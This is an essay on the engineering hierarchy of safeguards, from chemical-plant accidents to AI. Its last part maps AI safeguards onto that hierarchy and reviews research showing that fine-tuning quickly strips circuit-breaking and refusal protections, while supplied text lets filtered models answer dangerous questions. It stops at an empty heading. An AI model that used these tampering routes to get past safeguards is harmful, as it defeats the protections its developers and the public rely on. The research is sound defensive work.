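# The hierarchy of safeguards: inherent, passive, active and procedural

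## The four kinds of safeguard and how they came to be ranked

In chemical engineering, a safeguard is anything that makes an accident less likely or limits the harm it does. Engineers sort safeguards into four kinds and usually prefer them in this order: inherent (remove the hazard), passive (contain it with something that works without having to act), active (detect trouble and respond) and procedural (rely on people to follow rules). The preference goes back to Trevor Kletz, a British industrial chemist who argued in the 1970s that designers should try to remove hazards before adding equipment to control them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, later set down the four categories. Workplace safety and product standards have similar rankings, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether AI developers should adopt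 one too.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a property of a material, machine or system that can cause harm. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives the examples of a lawn mower's spinning blade, the flammability of gasoline, the toxicity of chlorine gas, and the energy in a cylinder of air compressed to 500 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. Bolting the cylinder to a wall lowers the risk by making it less likely to fall and rupture. The hazard is unchanged because the air inside holds as much energy as before.

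A hazard comes from a material or from the conditions in which people use it, so the only way to remove it is to change one or the other, as inherent safeguards do. Passive, active and procedural safeguards leave the hazard in place and are meant to keep it from hurting anyone.

### One reaction, four safeguards

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and heat makes most reactions go faster. If a reactor produces heat faster than its cooling system can remove it, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up, and the pressure rises as liquids boil and gases form. Engineers call this a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel.

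The inherent safeguard is a reaction that cannot overheat, so nothing has to detect or contain a runaway. A chemist might find another route to the same product that gives off very little heat, or dilute the ingredients so much that the mixture would stay cool even if they all reacted at once.

A passive safeguard is a physical feature that works without any sensing or moving parts. In Hendershot's example, the reaction's worst possible runaway reaches 120 psig, and the vessel can withstand 200 psig. The runaway can still happen, but the vessel will contain it even if nobody notices.

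That protection depends on the figure of 120 psig being right. At T2 Laboratories in Florida, which made a gasoline additive, the process normally ran at 50 psig in a vessel rated for 600 psig. In December 2007 the operators lost control of the intended reaction, and the heat set off a second one that nobody had planned for. Murphy and Ackroyd report in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that in later tests of the second reaction, pressure rose at about 2,200 bar a minute (one bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere). The vessel had a rupture disc, a membrane that bursts to let pressure out, but it was set to burst at 400 psi, and by the time the pressure reached that level the reaction was beyond control. Within seconds the vessel exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people. A stronger vessel can make an accident worse if its owners don't understand the reaction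 inside, since, as Murphy and Ackroyd add, this explosion would have released less energy if the vessel had given way sooner.

An active safeguard is a device that must detect a dangerous condition and act on it. For the runaway reaction, this could be an automatic shut-off in which a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes the feed line. Hendershot describes the same arrangement on a storage tank, where a switch senses that the liquid is nearing the top, shuts the feed valve and stops the pump. Every part has to work when it is needed. Some active safeguards act only after an accident has begun, such as a sprinkler that keeps a fire from spreading.

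Procedural safeguards, also called administrative controls, come last. They are rules, training courses, checklists and permits that work only if people follow them. Hendershot's example is an operator who has learned to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor fully if the temperature passes 75°C. The operator has to be watching, believe the reading, remember the instruction and carry it out in time. The thermometer and valves also have to work, so the procedure depends on hardware much as the automatic shut-off does, and also on the operator.

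Grass cutting gives a household example of each kind of safeguard. A string trimmer is inherently safer because it has no blade. A mower's deck is a passive safeguard that keeps feet away from the blade, and a "dead man" switch is an active one that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle. Steel-toed shoes are a procedural safeguard because they help only if the user puts them on.

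### Flixborough and "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak"

Until the 1970s, engineers usually made a plant safe by designing it, finding out what could go wrong, and then adding protective equipment. Kletz had spent years running plants for the chemical company ICI before becoming one of its first technical safety advisers. In 1974 a plant at Flixborough in northern England leaked cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the vapour cloud exploded. It was Britain's worst chemical accident up to that time.

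The leak came from a badly engineered bypass pipe, but Kletz was more interested in why there had been so much to leak. Each pass through the reactors converted only a small part of the cyclohexane, so the plant had to keep recirculating the rest. Kletz wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that most of what the plant held at any moment was getting "free rides". The liquid was also under pressure and hotter than its normal boiling point, so whatever escaped turned at once to vapour and spray. The inefficient process had made the plant dangerous, and Kletz's remedy, according to Flavell-While in *Trevor Kletz*, was to convert more of the raw material on each pass and so keep less of it on site.

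Kletz made the argument general in a 1977 lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry, printed the following year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable or toxic materials, and whether they could use less dangerous ones or run at lower temperatures and pressures. He accepted large inventories where they were essential, and thought that good design and operation could keep them under control. But he complained that designers had never consciously thought about the amount and had accepted whatever the process called for. Robin Turney, a safety consultant quoted by Flavell-While, says that engineers already understood the separate pieces but had "no concept bringing these together".

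The lecture contrasted removing hazards with all other safeguards. *Inherently Safer Plants*, from about 1991, gives a finer ranking. In it, Kletz compares three ways of dealing with fire. Water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive because it needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The best option is a material that does not burn. This gives the order inherent, passive, active, but Kletz does not treat procedures as a fourth kind.

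Hendershot credits the four categories to a 1996 CCPS book, then ranks them without citing a source. The first three ranks had appeared in Kletz's work some years before that book. It is unclear who first ranked all four.

### Four ways to make a design inherently safer

The CCPS names four strategies designers can use to remove a hazard: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimizing means keeping less of the dangerous material, or less energy, in the system. Hendershot describes a European company that used phosgene, a highly toxic gas, to make fine chemicals and stored many tons of it between processes. The company built a small continuous unit that made phosgene on demand and fed it directly to the process that used it, without storing it.

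Substitution replaces a material or a reaction with a less dangerous one. Manufacturers once made acrylate esters with acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride, which between them are flammable, toxic and corrosive. Most now start from propylene. The newer process still has a serious fire hazard, so Hendershot calls it inherently safer rather than inherently safe.

When a process needs a dangerous material, a designer can moderate the hazard by using the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. One plant switched from pure ammonia to a 28 percent solution in water. This cut the distance a hazardous cloud would travel downwind after a leak by up to 90 percent, depending on the weather and the kind of leak.

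Simplifying means removing complications that give people and equipment more chances to fail. Kletz's examples include translucent plastic storage tanks for liquids that do not burn. The operator can see how full the tank is, so the plant may not need a level gauge that could fail.

Kletz's own list was slightly different. Its four items were intensification (the CCPS's "minimize"), substitution, attenuation ("moderate") and limitation of effects, which meant changing the design or the conditions of use so that a failure does less damage. Timing matters for all of these, and most of all for substitution. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that chemists can change a solvent or a raw material fairly easily while developing a process, but only with difficulty later in the project.

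### What the ranking claims

Hendershot ranks the four kinds of safeguard by reliability and robustness, not cost, and says the order holds "usually (but not always)". Each step down the list adds something that has to go right. A passive safeguard such as a wall must be there and be strong enough, an active one needs its sensor and valve to work, and a procedural one needs the operator to act. This is a good reason to expect inherent safeguards to fail less often than procedures in general, but it does not guarantee that a particular vessel will do better than a particular shut-off, as T2 Laboratories shows.

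The ranking also shows which kind of safeguard to consider first, and Hendershot expects real plants to need most or all of the four kinds. This is partly because a plant has many hazards, and a design is inherently safer only with respect to some of them. Removing one hazard can even create another. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with gasoline, which has to burn to work as a fuel. A refinery can hold less gasoline at a time, but beyond that it has to rely on walls, detectors and trained staff.

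Engineers can disagree about which category a safeguard belongs to. Hendershot classes the 200 psig vessel as passive, because the pressure still occurs and the steel contains it. Other engineers would call it inherent, because its strength is part of the basic design and nobody can switch it off. The same problem arises in Murphy and Ackroyd's account of a 2008 explosion at an insecticide plant in West Virginia. A runaway reaction burst a vessel close to a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had escaped at Bhopal in 1984. The tank survived, partly because it had water cannons to keep it cool and a shield against flying debris. Murphy and Ackroyd present these as examples of "moderation", a form of inherent safety, but by Hendershot's definitions the shield is passive and the cannons are active.

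Calling a safeguard "inherent" moves it to the top of the ranking without making it any stronger. The label therefore matters little to a plant designer if the protection is sound, but more to anyone who wants to use the ranking as an argument.

### Related rankings

Two other lists follow the same idea. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes a five-level "hierarchy of controls" for workplaces. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach...* (Ajslev, Møller and colleagues, 2022), a study of Danish building sites, defines the levels. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of international safety standards, has three steps. The lists line up roughly as follows.

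| Chemical engineering | NIOSH hierarchy of controls | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Elimination; substitution | Inherently safe design |
| Passive | Engineering controls | Guards and protective devices |
| Active | Engineering controls | Guards and protective devices |
| Procedural | Administrative controls; personal protective equipment | Information for users |

The main difference is that the chemical engineers' list ranks a fixed guard above an automatic lock, while NIOSH groups them together as engineering controls. An engineering control is any change to equipment or surroundings, rather than to how people behave. NIOSH also puts helmets and safety shoes on their own level, below training and procedures.

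### Rules that require firms to consider safer designs

Industry has been slow to take up inherently safer designs. Kletz's example was Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment while holding far less material. Few companies bought one. Operating managers distrusted rotating machinery, and project managers thought the saving on the whole plant was too small to justify the risk of delays.

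Some US regulators have responded by making firms at least study the alternatives. New Jersey already had such a programme when the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew up its own rule, issued in 2024. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the 2024 rule requires many refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies, considering inherent, passive, active and procedural measures. Some of them, including plants with a recent accident, must also assess whether an inherently safer design is practicable. The rule does not require any plant to adopt that design, but the plants that must assess it also have to put in place at least one practicable passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that protects about as well.

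The deadline for compliance is 10 May 2027, but the requirement may be dropped before then. In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop it for existing plants and keep it only for new processes. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's briefing from August, put the final decision in late 2026. On 24 September Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal. The 2024 requirements remain in force until EPA issues a final rule. EPA objects to their cost and to the lack of data showing that such analyses prevent accidents.

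## What the evidence says about the ranking

If safeguards lower in the order depend on more things going right, they should fail more often. Engineers have published figures that allow a rough check. These figures give the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed.

### How often safeguards fail

An inherent safeguard has no failure rate, because it removes the hazard and leaves nothing that has to work. Engineers commonly assume that a containment wall around a storage tank will fail in 1 of every 100 spills. Automatic shut-offs vary more, and the international standard IEC 61511 grades them by reliability. Those in the lowest grade fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100 when needed, and those in the third grade between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives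 a typical failure rate of 1 in 10 for an operator who has to take the right action. It allows 1 in 100 at best, where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them.

A typical operator is therefore ten times as likely to fail as a wall, which fits the ranking. But the ranking doesn't always hold. A third-grade shut-off is at least ten times as reliable as the wall, and an exceptionally well-supported operator is as reliable as the wall.

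These are round numbers for accidental failures, and they don't show how often a safeguard would fail against an intelligent opponent looking for a way past it. They are also easy to misuse. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, complain that companies pick values from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them. Bridges and Dowell helped originate layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method that uses these figures. Most companies they deal with accept that they must test their hardware, but most have no programme for testing whether operators respond to critical alarms, so the figure for operators is the one that plants are least likely to have checked.

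### A worked example

LOPA starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. For example, the system that controls the level in a tank might fail while the tank is filling with petrol. HSE advises assuming that an ordinary control system fails at least once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years, which is rounded here to once in ten. The tank has an alarm to alert an operator, an automatic shut-off and a containment wall.

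| What fails | Probability | How often everything so far fails |
|---|---|---|
| Level control | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| Operator answering the alarm | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Automatic shut-off | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Containment wall | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

Petrol is expected to escape beyond the wall about once in a million years. Without the operator, that would rise to about once in 100,000 years, so the operator cuts the risk tenfold despite being the least reliable safeguard here.

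The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the level control, the alarm and the shut-off all read from one gauge. If the gauge sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank, the alarm stays silent and the shut-off stays open. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. If a stuck gauge accounts for half of all level-control failures, it will start an overfill once in 20 years with only the wall left to contain the petrol. Petrol then escapes about once in 2,000 years, 500 times the rate in the table. Even if the gauge caused only one control failure in a hundred, the true rate would be about ten times the calculated one. A second alarm on the same gauge would not change either result.

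The wall still works because it does not depend on the gauge. This independence may be a better argument for passive safeguards than their failure rate, since a device with no sensor, power supply or software has fewer parts it could share with anything else.

Engineers have rules against this problem. Under IEC 61511, which HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* cites as good practice, a shut-off may not share a device with the control system if that device's failure could both start the accident and disable the shut-off. The only exception is when an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. Bridges and colleagues call independence LOPA's most important rule and say that companies seldom break it on purpose. But some have counted a single shut-off with two sensors and two valves as two separate systems, although both halves ran through the same controller. Counting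 it twice lowers the calculated failure probability without any change to the plant. The rule also covers people, so an analyst may count a given shift or work team only once in each scenario.

Hardware can also fail because of the procedures around it. Pressure relief valves open by themselves when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, but many have a second valve beside them that workers close during maintenance. If someone forgets to reopen the second valve, the relief valve is useless. Several companies shared their data on this with the committee writing a CCPS guideline. The relief valves themselves failed between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time, while workers had left the second valve shut between 1 and 4 percent of the time, even though it carried a tag certifying that it was open. The committee decided that plants with this arrangement must assume a failure probability of 0.1, the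 same as for a typical operator, until they can prove that they do better or install something more reliable, such as a three-way valve that always leaves one path open.

The same thing happens with automatic shut-offs when workers leave them switched off after a test or calibrate them wrongly. Bridges and colleagues say that counting such errors can lower a system's nominal third-grade rating to first-grade. The hierarchy may therefore rank procedures correctly but place equipment that depends on them too high.

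### Bhopal

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, over the surrounding city. Thousands of people died, more than in any other accident in the industry's history. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The plant made methyl isocyanate in one step, stored tons of it in tanks, and used it up in a later step. Water got into one tank and set off a reaction that produced heat and gas until the pressure forced the contents out.

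The plant had several safeguards against this. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cool, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber should have neutralized escaping gas, but it was on standby and could not cope with the flow. A flare should have burned off what was left, but workers had disconnected it for repairs. Poor management was the common cause. The plant was losing money and had cut back on maintenance and staff, which weakened all the safeguards together. An analyst who multiplied three small failure probabilities would therefore have badly underestimated the risk.

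The stock of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal was avoidable. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, notes that similar plants around the world had the same tank design and protective systems, and that companies justified the large inventories by arguing that an accident was unlikely enough. After Bhopal, Union Carbide cut or eliminated such storage at all of them. Reacting the same raw materials in a different order could also make the same insecticide without producing methyl isocyanate, although that route still needed phosgene, which is also highly toxic.

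Bhopal shows that safeguards differ in how bad the worst case can be, though one disaster cannot show how often they fail, and a better-run plant might have kept these working. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), which examined the West Virginia plant whose MIC tank had survived the 2008 explosion, states that every kind of safeguard can make the worst accident less likely, but that an inherently safer process can also limit its size. The Bhopal tank held roughly 40 tons. If it had held one ton, no combination of broken equipment and human error could have released more than that. This argument does not depend on failure probabilities, and it matters most where the worst case is catastrophic and the probabilities are doubtful.

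### Studies of workplace injuries

Major chemical accidents are too rare to compare their rates across plants that use different kinds of safeguard, but ordinary workplace injuries are common enough. The broadest attempt at such a comparison is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review published by the Campbell Collaboration, which specializes in systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 100 studies of 120 safety interventions, found in a search that ended in July 2015.

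Twenty of the interventions had randomized trials. Another 43 had studies that measured a group before and after a change and compared it with a group that did not make the change, and 57 had repeated measurements over time, often without a control group. The reviewers rated the evidence as high quality for 38 interventions, moderate for 32 and low for 50.

They reported most results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the intervention made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the odds of injury. The range in brackets is the 95 percent confidence interval. If it includes 1, the result could be due to chance.

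| Intervention | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls, pooled, first year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Safety teaching, pooled, first year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Back-injury training and coaching, US postal workers | 1.11 (0.90–1.37) |
| Driver training, Swedish telephone company | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws, West Virginia | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
| Training and site visits for loggers, West Virginia | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |

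Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that engineering controls prevent more injuries than other approaches. Programmes aimed at individual workers mostly had little or no effect by themselves, although the Swedish driving course was an exception. In the two logging studies, companies that replaced chainsaws with machines cut the odds of injury by about three quarters, while a programme of training and inspections in the same state had no measurable effect.

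Engineering controls worked best when nobody had to decide to use them. Needlestick injuries fell by 51 and 80 percent at two hospitals that brought in safer needles and removed the old ones, and by 22 percent at a Texas hospital that left the old ones available. Other hospitals bought equipment for lifting patients, but at one medical centre few staff used it and injuries did not fall.

This is good evidence for changing equipment before trying to change behaviour, but much weaker evidence for the chemical engineers' four-part order. The reviewers counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, along with machine guards and safer tools, so their pooled result cannot show whether removing a hazard works better than guarding against it. They also compared "passive" with "active" controls, but they defined a passive control as one that workers do not have to choose to use, so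 an automatic shut-off would count as passive. In the studies with repeated measurements, the results for the two kinds were almost the same, at 0.58 for passive and 0.55 for active, though the result for active controls was less certain.

The bottom of the ranking is also largely untested. The reviewers found only two studies of administrative controls in the strict sense, such as new policies and safety management systems, and judged the evidence insufficient. Very few studies in the review concerned deaths. A self-retracting needle prevents a frequent, minor injury with a single obvious cause, and it is uncertain how much the evidence on such needles applies to a once-in-a-century explosion.

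More recent research has not filled these gaps. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) covers 53 reviews published since 2015. Only four dealt mainly with technology and engineering, compared with twelve on education and training. Most of the reviews that rated their underlying studies found them poor or middling, and according to several, small samples and weak designs had probably exaggerated the effects. The 2022 review remains the best evidence on the ranking, although it was already seven years out of date when it was published.

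### The case against ranking

The most direct challenge to the ranking comes from medicine, where safety experts have long urged hospitals to copy high-risk industries. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) uses the NIOSH hierarchy to classify 42 measures that four British hospital teams planned against hazards they had found in their own work. Thirty-five were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution, in which a hospital replaced three kinds of pump for preventing blood clots with a single standard one.

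The teams had chosen badly by the hierarchy's standards, but Liberati and colleagues think the hierarchy may be at fault. The label "administrative" covered a trolley stocked with everything needed to treat sepsis, extra hours for ward pharmacists, structured handovers between shifts and a noticeboard praising the best performers. These are unlikely to be equally weak. "Training" is just as broad, since it can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation for a whole team. The researchers also argue that a measure's fit to the hazard matters most. If patients come to harm because staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than any new equipment. A measure's success can also depend on support from managers and senior doctors, which the hierarchy does not reflect.

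The Campbell review contains better support for this view than the hospital study does. A Norwegian metalworking firm made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93 percent, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. Safety glasses and a rule about wearing them belong at the bottom of the NIOSH hierarchy. The study only tracked one firm's injury rates over time, but such a large fall is hard to dismiss.

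Engineering controls could also have done better partly because they had narrower targets. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that engineering changes usually target one hazard, whereas the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury through general safety training. A fair test would aim both approaches at the same hazard, and two studies in the review came close. Among young workers who opened boxes with knives, a safer cutter did better than training (0.51 against 0.91). In a randomized trial on hospital wards, an hour-long interactive session about needlestick injuries did better than safer needles (0.45 against 0.72). Both studies were small, and all four results could be due to chance.

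Liberati and colleagues did not measure whether any of the 42 measures made patients safer. Their study shows that hospitals rely heavily on administrative controls, which is equally consistent with the hierarchy being wrong and, as they acknowledge, with hospitals being bad at controlling hazards. Safeguards can also be judged by both fit and rank. A safeguard that does not address the hazard is useless whatever its rank, but among those that do, there is still reason to prefer one that works without anyone remembering to use it. The criticism does count against relying on a safeguard's rank instead of finding out what it does.

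### Safer against which hazard?

Household refrigerators show how removing one hazard can create another. Early models ran on gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Around 1930 manufacturers began to switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where they could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out.

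CFCs were inherently safer with respect to fire and poisoning but damaged the ozone layer. The National Research Council committee noted that a substitution can also introduce a new danger that staff need a new procedure to manage, so an inherent safeguard can create the need for a procedural one. The CCPS also warned, in a definition it wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, that a change can move risk from one group to another. CFCs did this by protecting the households that owned refrigerators while exposing everyone else to some risk.

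The ranking does not help people choose between hazards of different kinds. That takes an estimate of how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how much, and in 1930 nobody could have made that estimate for the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer. Later refrigerants have involved similar trade-offs. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Many new household refrigerators use isobutane, which brings back the fire hazard that CFCs had removed, though manufacturers limit it by usually putting less than 150 grams in each refrigerator.

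## The case for inherently safe AI designs

Most AI safeguards have a rough counterpart in the chemical engineers' list.

| Kind | AI examples | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Never training a dangerous capability into the model; never connecting the model to a tool | Nothing, provided the capability or connection really is missing |
| Passive | Isolating the model's computers from outside networks | The isolation must have no gaps |
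| Active | Classifiers that screen requests and answers; monitors that halt a task | The software must recognise the danger and act in time |
| Procedural | Usage policies; human approval of risky actions | People must follow the rules and judge correctly |

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous.

Some of these placements are disputable. Network isolation is passive if the computer has no link to anything outside. But engineers usually isolate AI models with software, and a firewall that inspects messages and blocks some of them is closer to an active safeguard. Isolation also overlaps with the top row, because blocking a model's internet connection has much the same effect as never connecting it. Human approval is procedural, but partly active if software holds each action until someone clicks a button.

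Refusal training is harder to classify, but it is more like an active safeguard than an inherent one. Developers give a model many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, until it learns to decline such requests. The habit resembles an inherent safeguard in that it is part of the model and has no off switch, but the model still has the harmful capability and must recognise every harmful request as harmful.

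### The argument for removing the hazard

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applied a similar set of categories to AI: inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as extra strength), "safe fail" (staying safe after a failure, as a fuse does) and procedural safeguards. Its example of inherent safety was an airship that uses no hydrogen.

Varshney and Alemzadeh were concerned about models that learn false patterns from their training data. A model that diagnoses disease from X-rays, for example, might learn to recognise the scanner used at a hospital with many sick patients. They recommended using models simple enough for people to read and leaving out any input that does not cause the outcome. A person could then find and delete a bad rule before anyone relied on it. They did not count explaining an opaque model afterwards as inherent safety, because the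 explanation is not the rule the model uses. They accepted that simpler models might score worse on standard measures of accuracy.

Frontier AI models are far too complex to meet that standard. The debate about them mostly concerns dangerous capabilities, such as being able to explain how to make a biological weapon. The inherent safeguard is to build a model that lacks those capabilities.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI research pays too little attention to designs in which the hazard does not exist. They work in the tradition of systems safety, which looks for the causes of accidents in how people, equipment and organisations interact. In their view, most AI safety work tries to improve one component at a time, by training the model to behave safely, testing it for failures, adding filters, or leaving users to catch the failures that remain. A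 system without the hazard would need fewer of these measures.

A model that chose patients for extra medical care used their past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had cost less to treat for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. They could have corrected the model's scores afterwards, but measuring illness directly would have removed this source of error.

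*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on Guide 51, which puts inherently safe design first. The researchers prefer Guide 51 to a more general risk standard because it deals specifically with preventing harm to people. Their review of safeguards covers training data first, then the model, the system around it and the wider world. That order is consistent with Guide 51, but companies also build and release AI products in that order, so it is only weak evidence that the researchers rank one group of safeguards above another.

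### Tools and proven limits

Some proposals would remove much more than a single capability. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes may outperform any scientist at that task, but it is not useful for anything else and does not act by itself. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools like this instead of autonomous general agents, and wants governments to limit the computing power used for the largest systems.

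In the CCPS's terms, replacing an agent with a tool is substitution, and limiting computing power is minimization. The substitution may not last, because a user can turn a general-purpose tool into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions and returns the results. This is harder with a narrow tool such as the protein program, so Aguirre's proposal depends more on keeping systems narrow than on withholding autonomy.

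Another proposal is to allow powerful systems only within proven limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system will stay within them. The proof is only as reliable as the model of the world. T2 Laboratories had the same problem with its reactor, which was strong enough only for the reaction its owners knew about. A proven limit also leaves the capability in place, so it resembles a strong reactor vessel more than a harmless reaction.

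### Design first in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains a ranking much like Guide 51's. Under Article 9, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they must give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training.

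"High-risk" here refers mainly to how a system is used, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so Article 9 does not oblige a frontier developer to leave biology out of a model's training. "Design and development" is also broad. A company could argue that a classifier it built into the product from the start is part of the design, although a chemical engineer would call it an active safeguard.

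Article 9 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best experimental evidence for inherently safer AI comes from training-data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the text a model learns from. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can screen every request, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it without screening and train it further.

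In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that had never read about certain topics in biology would stay ignorant of them. They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by the standards of frontier AI.

The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final stage. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored about half of them. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training.

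The researchers then tested the models on a public set of expert-written questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous, such as how certain viruses mutate. Some questions were easy to guess, and choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent, so the researchers dropped any that other models could answer without seeing the question. In the harder form of the test, which did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did as well as an unfiltered model.

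They next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, in this case scientific papers on the removed topics. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

This is strong evidence that filtering makes tampering harder, though not impossible. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a government or a large company could continue for much longer. A factory that has no methyl isocyanate cannot leak it, but a model with no knowledge of virology can still be taught some, so its protection is better measured by how much time and computing power that would take.

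### Suppressed knowledge can return

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning techniques try to erase or suppress that knowledge after training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest suppression methods, which disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering in ordinary tests and slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so someone who only asked the models questions would have had little reason to prefer either method.

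Further training soon made circuit breaking ineffective, even when it used ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The same training didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of those threats. In earlier studies, other researchers had undone existing safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One explanation, from a 2023 paper that O'Brien and colleagues quote, is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath.

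Suppression is therefore easy to mistake for an inherent safeguard, but in use it is more like the fire insulation in Kletz's comparison, which a maintenance crew can remove without thinking about fire. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could likewise remove the protection without knowing it was there.

### What filtering leaves behind

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. Given the passage, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

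This supports Kroll and colleagues' warning against judging safety one component at a time. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine may give the whole system the knowledge the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the passage can also read it, so the model may not add much. That is reasonable for a question with a one-line answer, but less reassuring if the user needs help understanding the passage or combining it with twenty others.

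The same weakness could be useful in closed models. A developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model itself would be inherently safer, but the database would need a procedural safeguard in the form of rules about whom to trust.

The experiment measured factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in the original test. A much more capable model might use the biology that remained to work out some of what was missing.

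Filtering also seems better suited to complex knowledge than to simple tendencies such as toxicity (insulting or hateful language). A model is unlikely to guess the details of a laboratory method it has never read about, but it could learn to be insulting from a few examples in a prompt, because that takes very little knowledge. Recklessness is also a tendency, and it is hard to see which documents a developer would remove to prevent it.

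### Anthropic's test incidents

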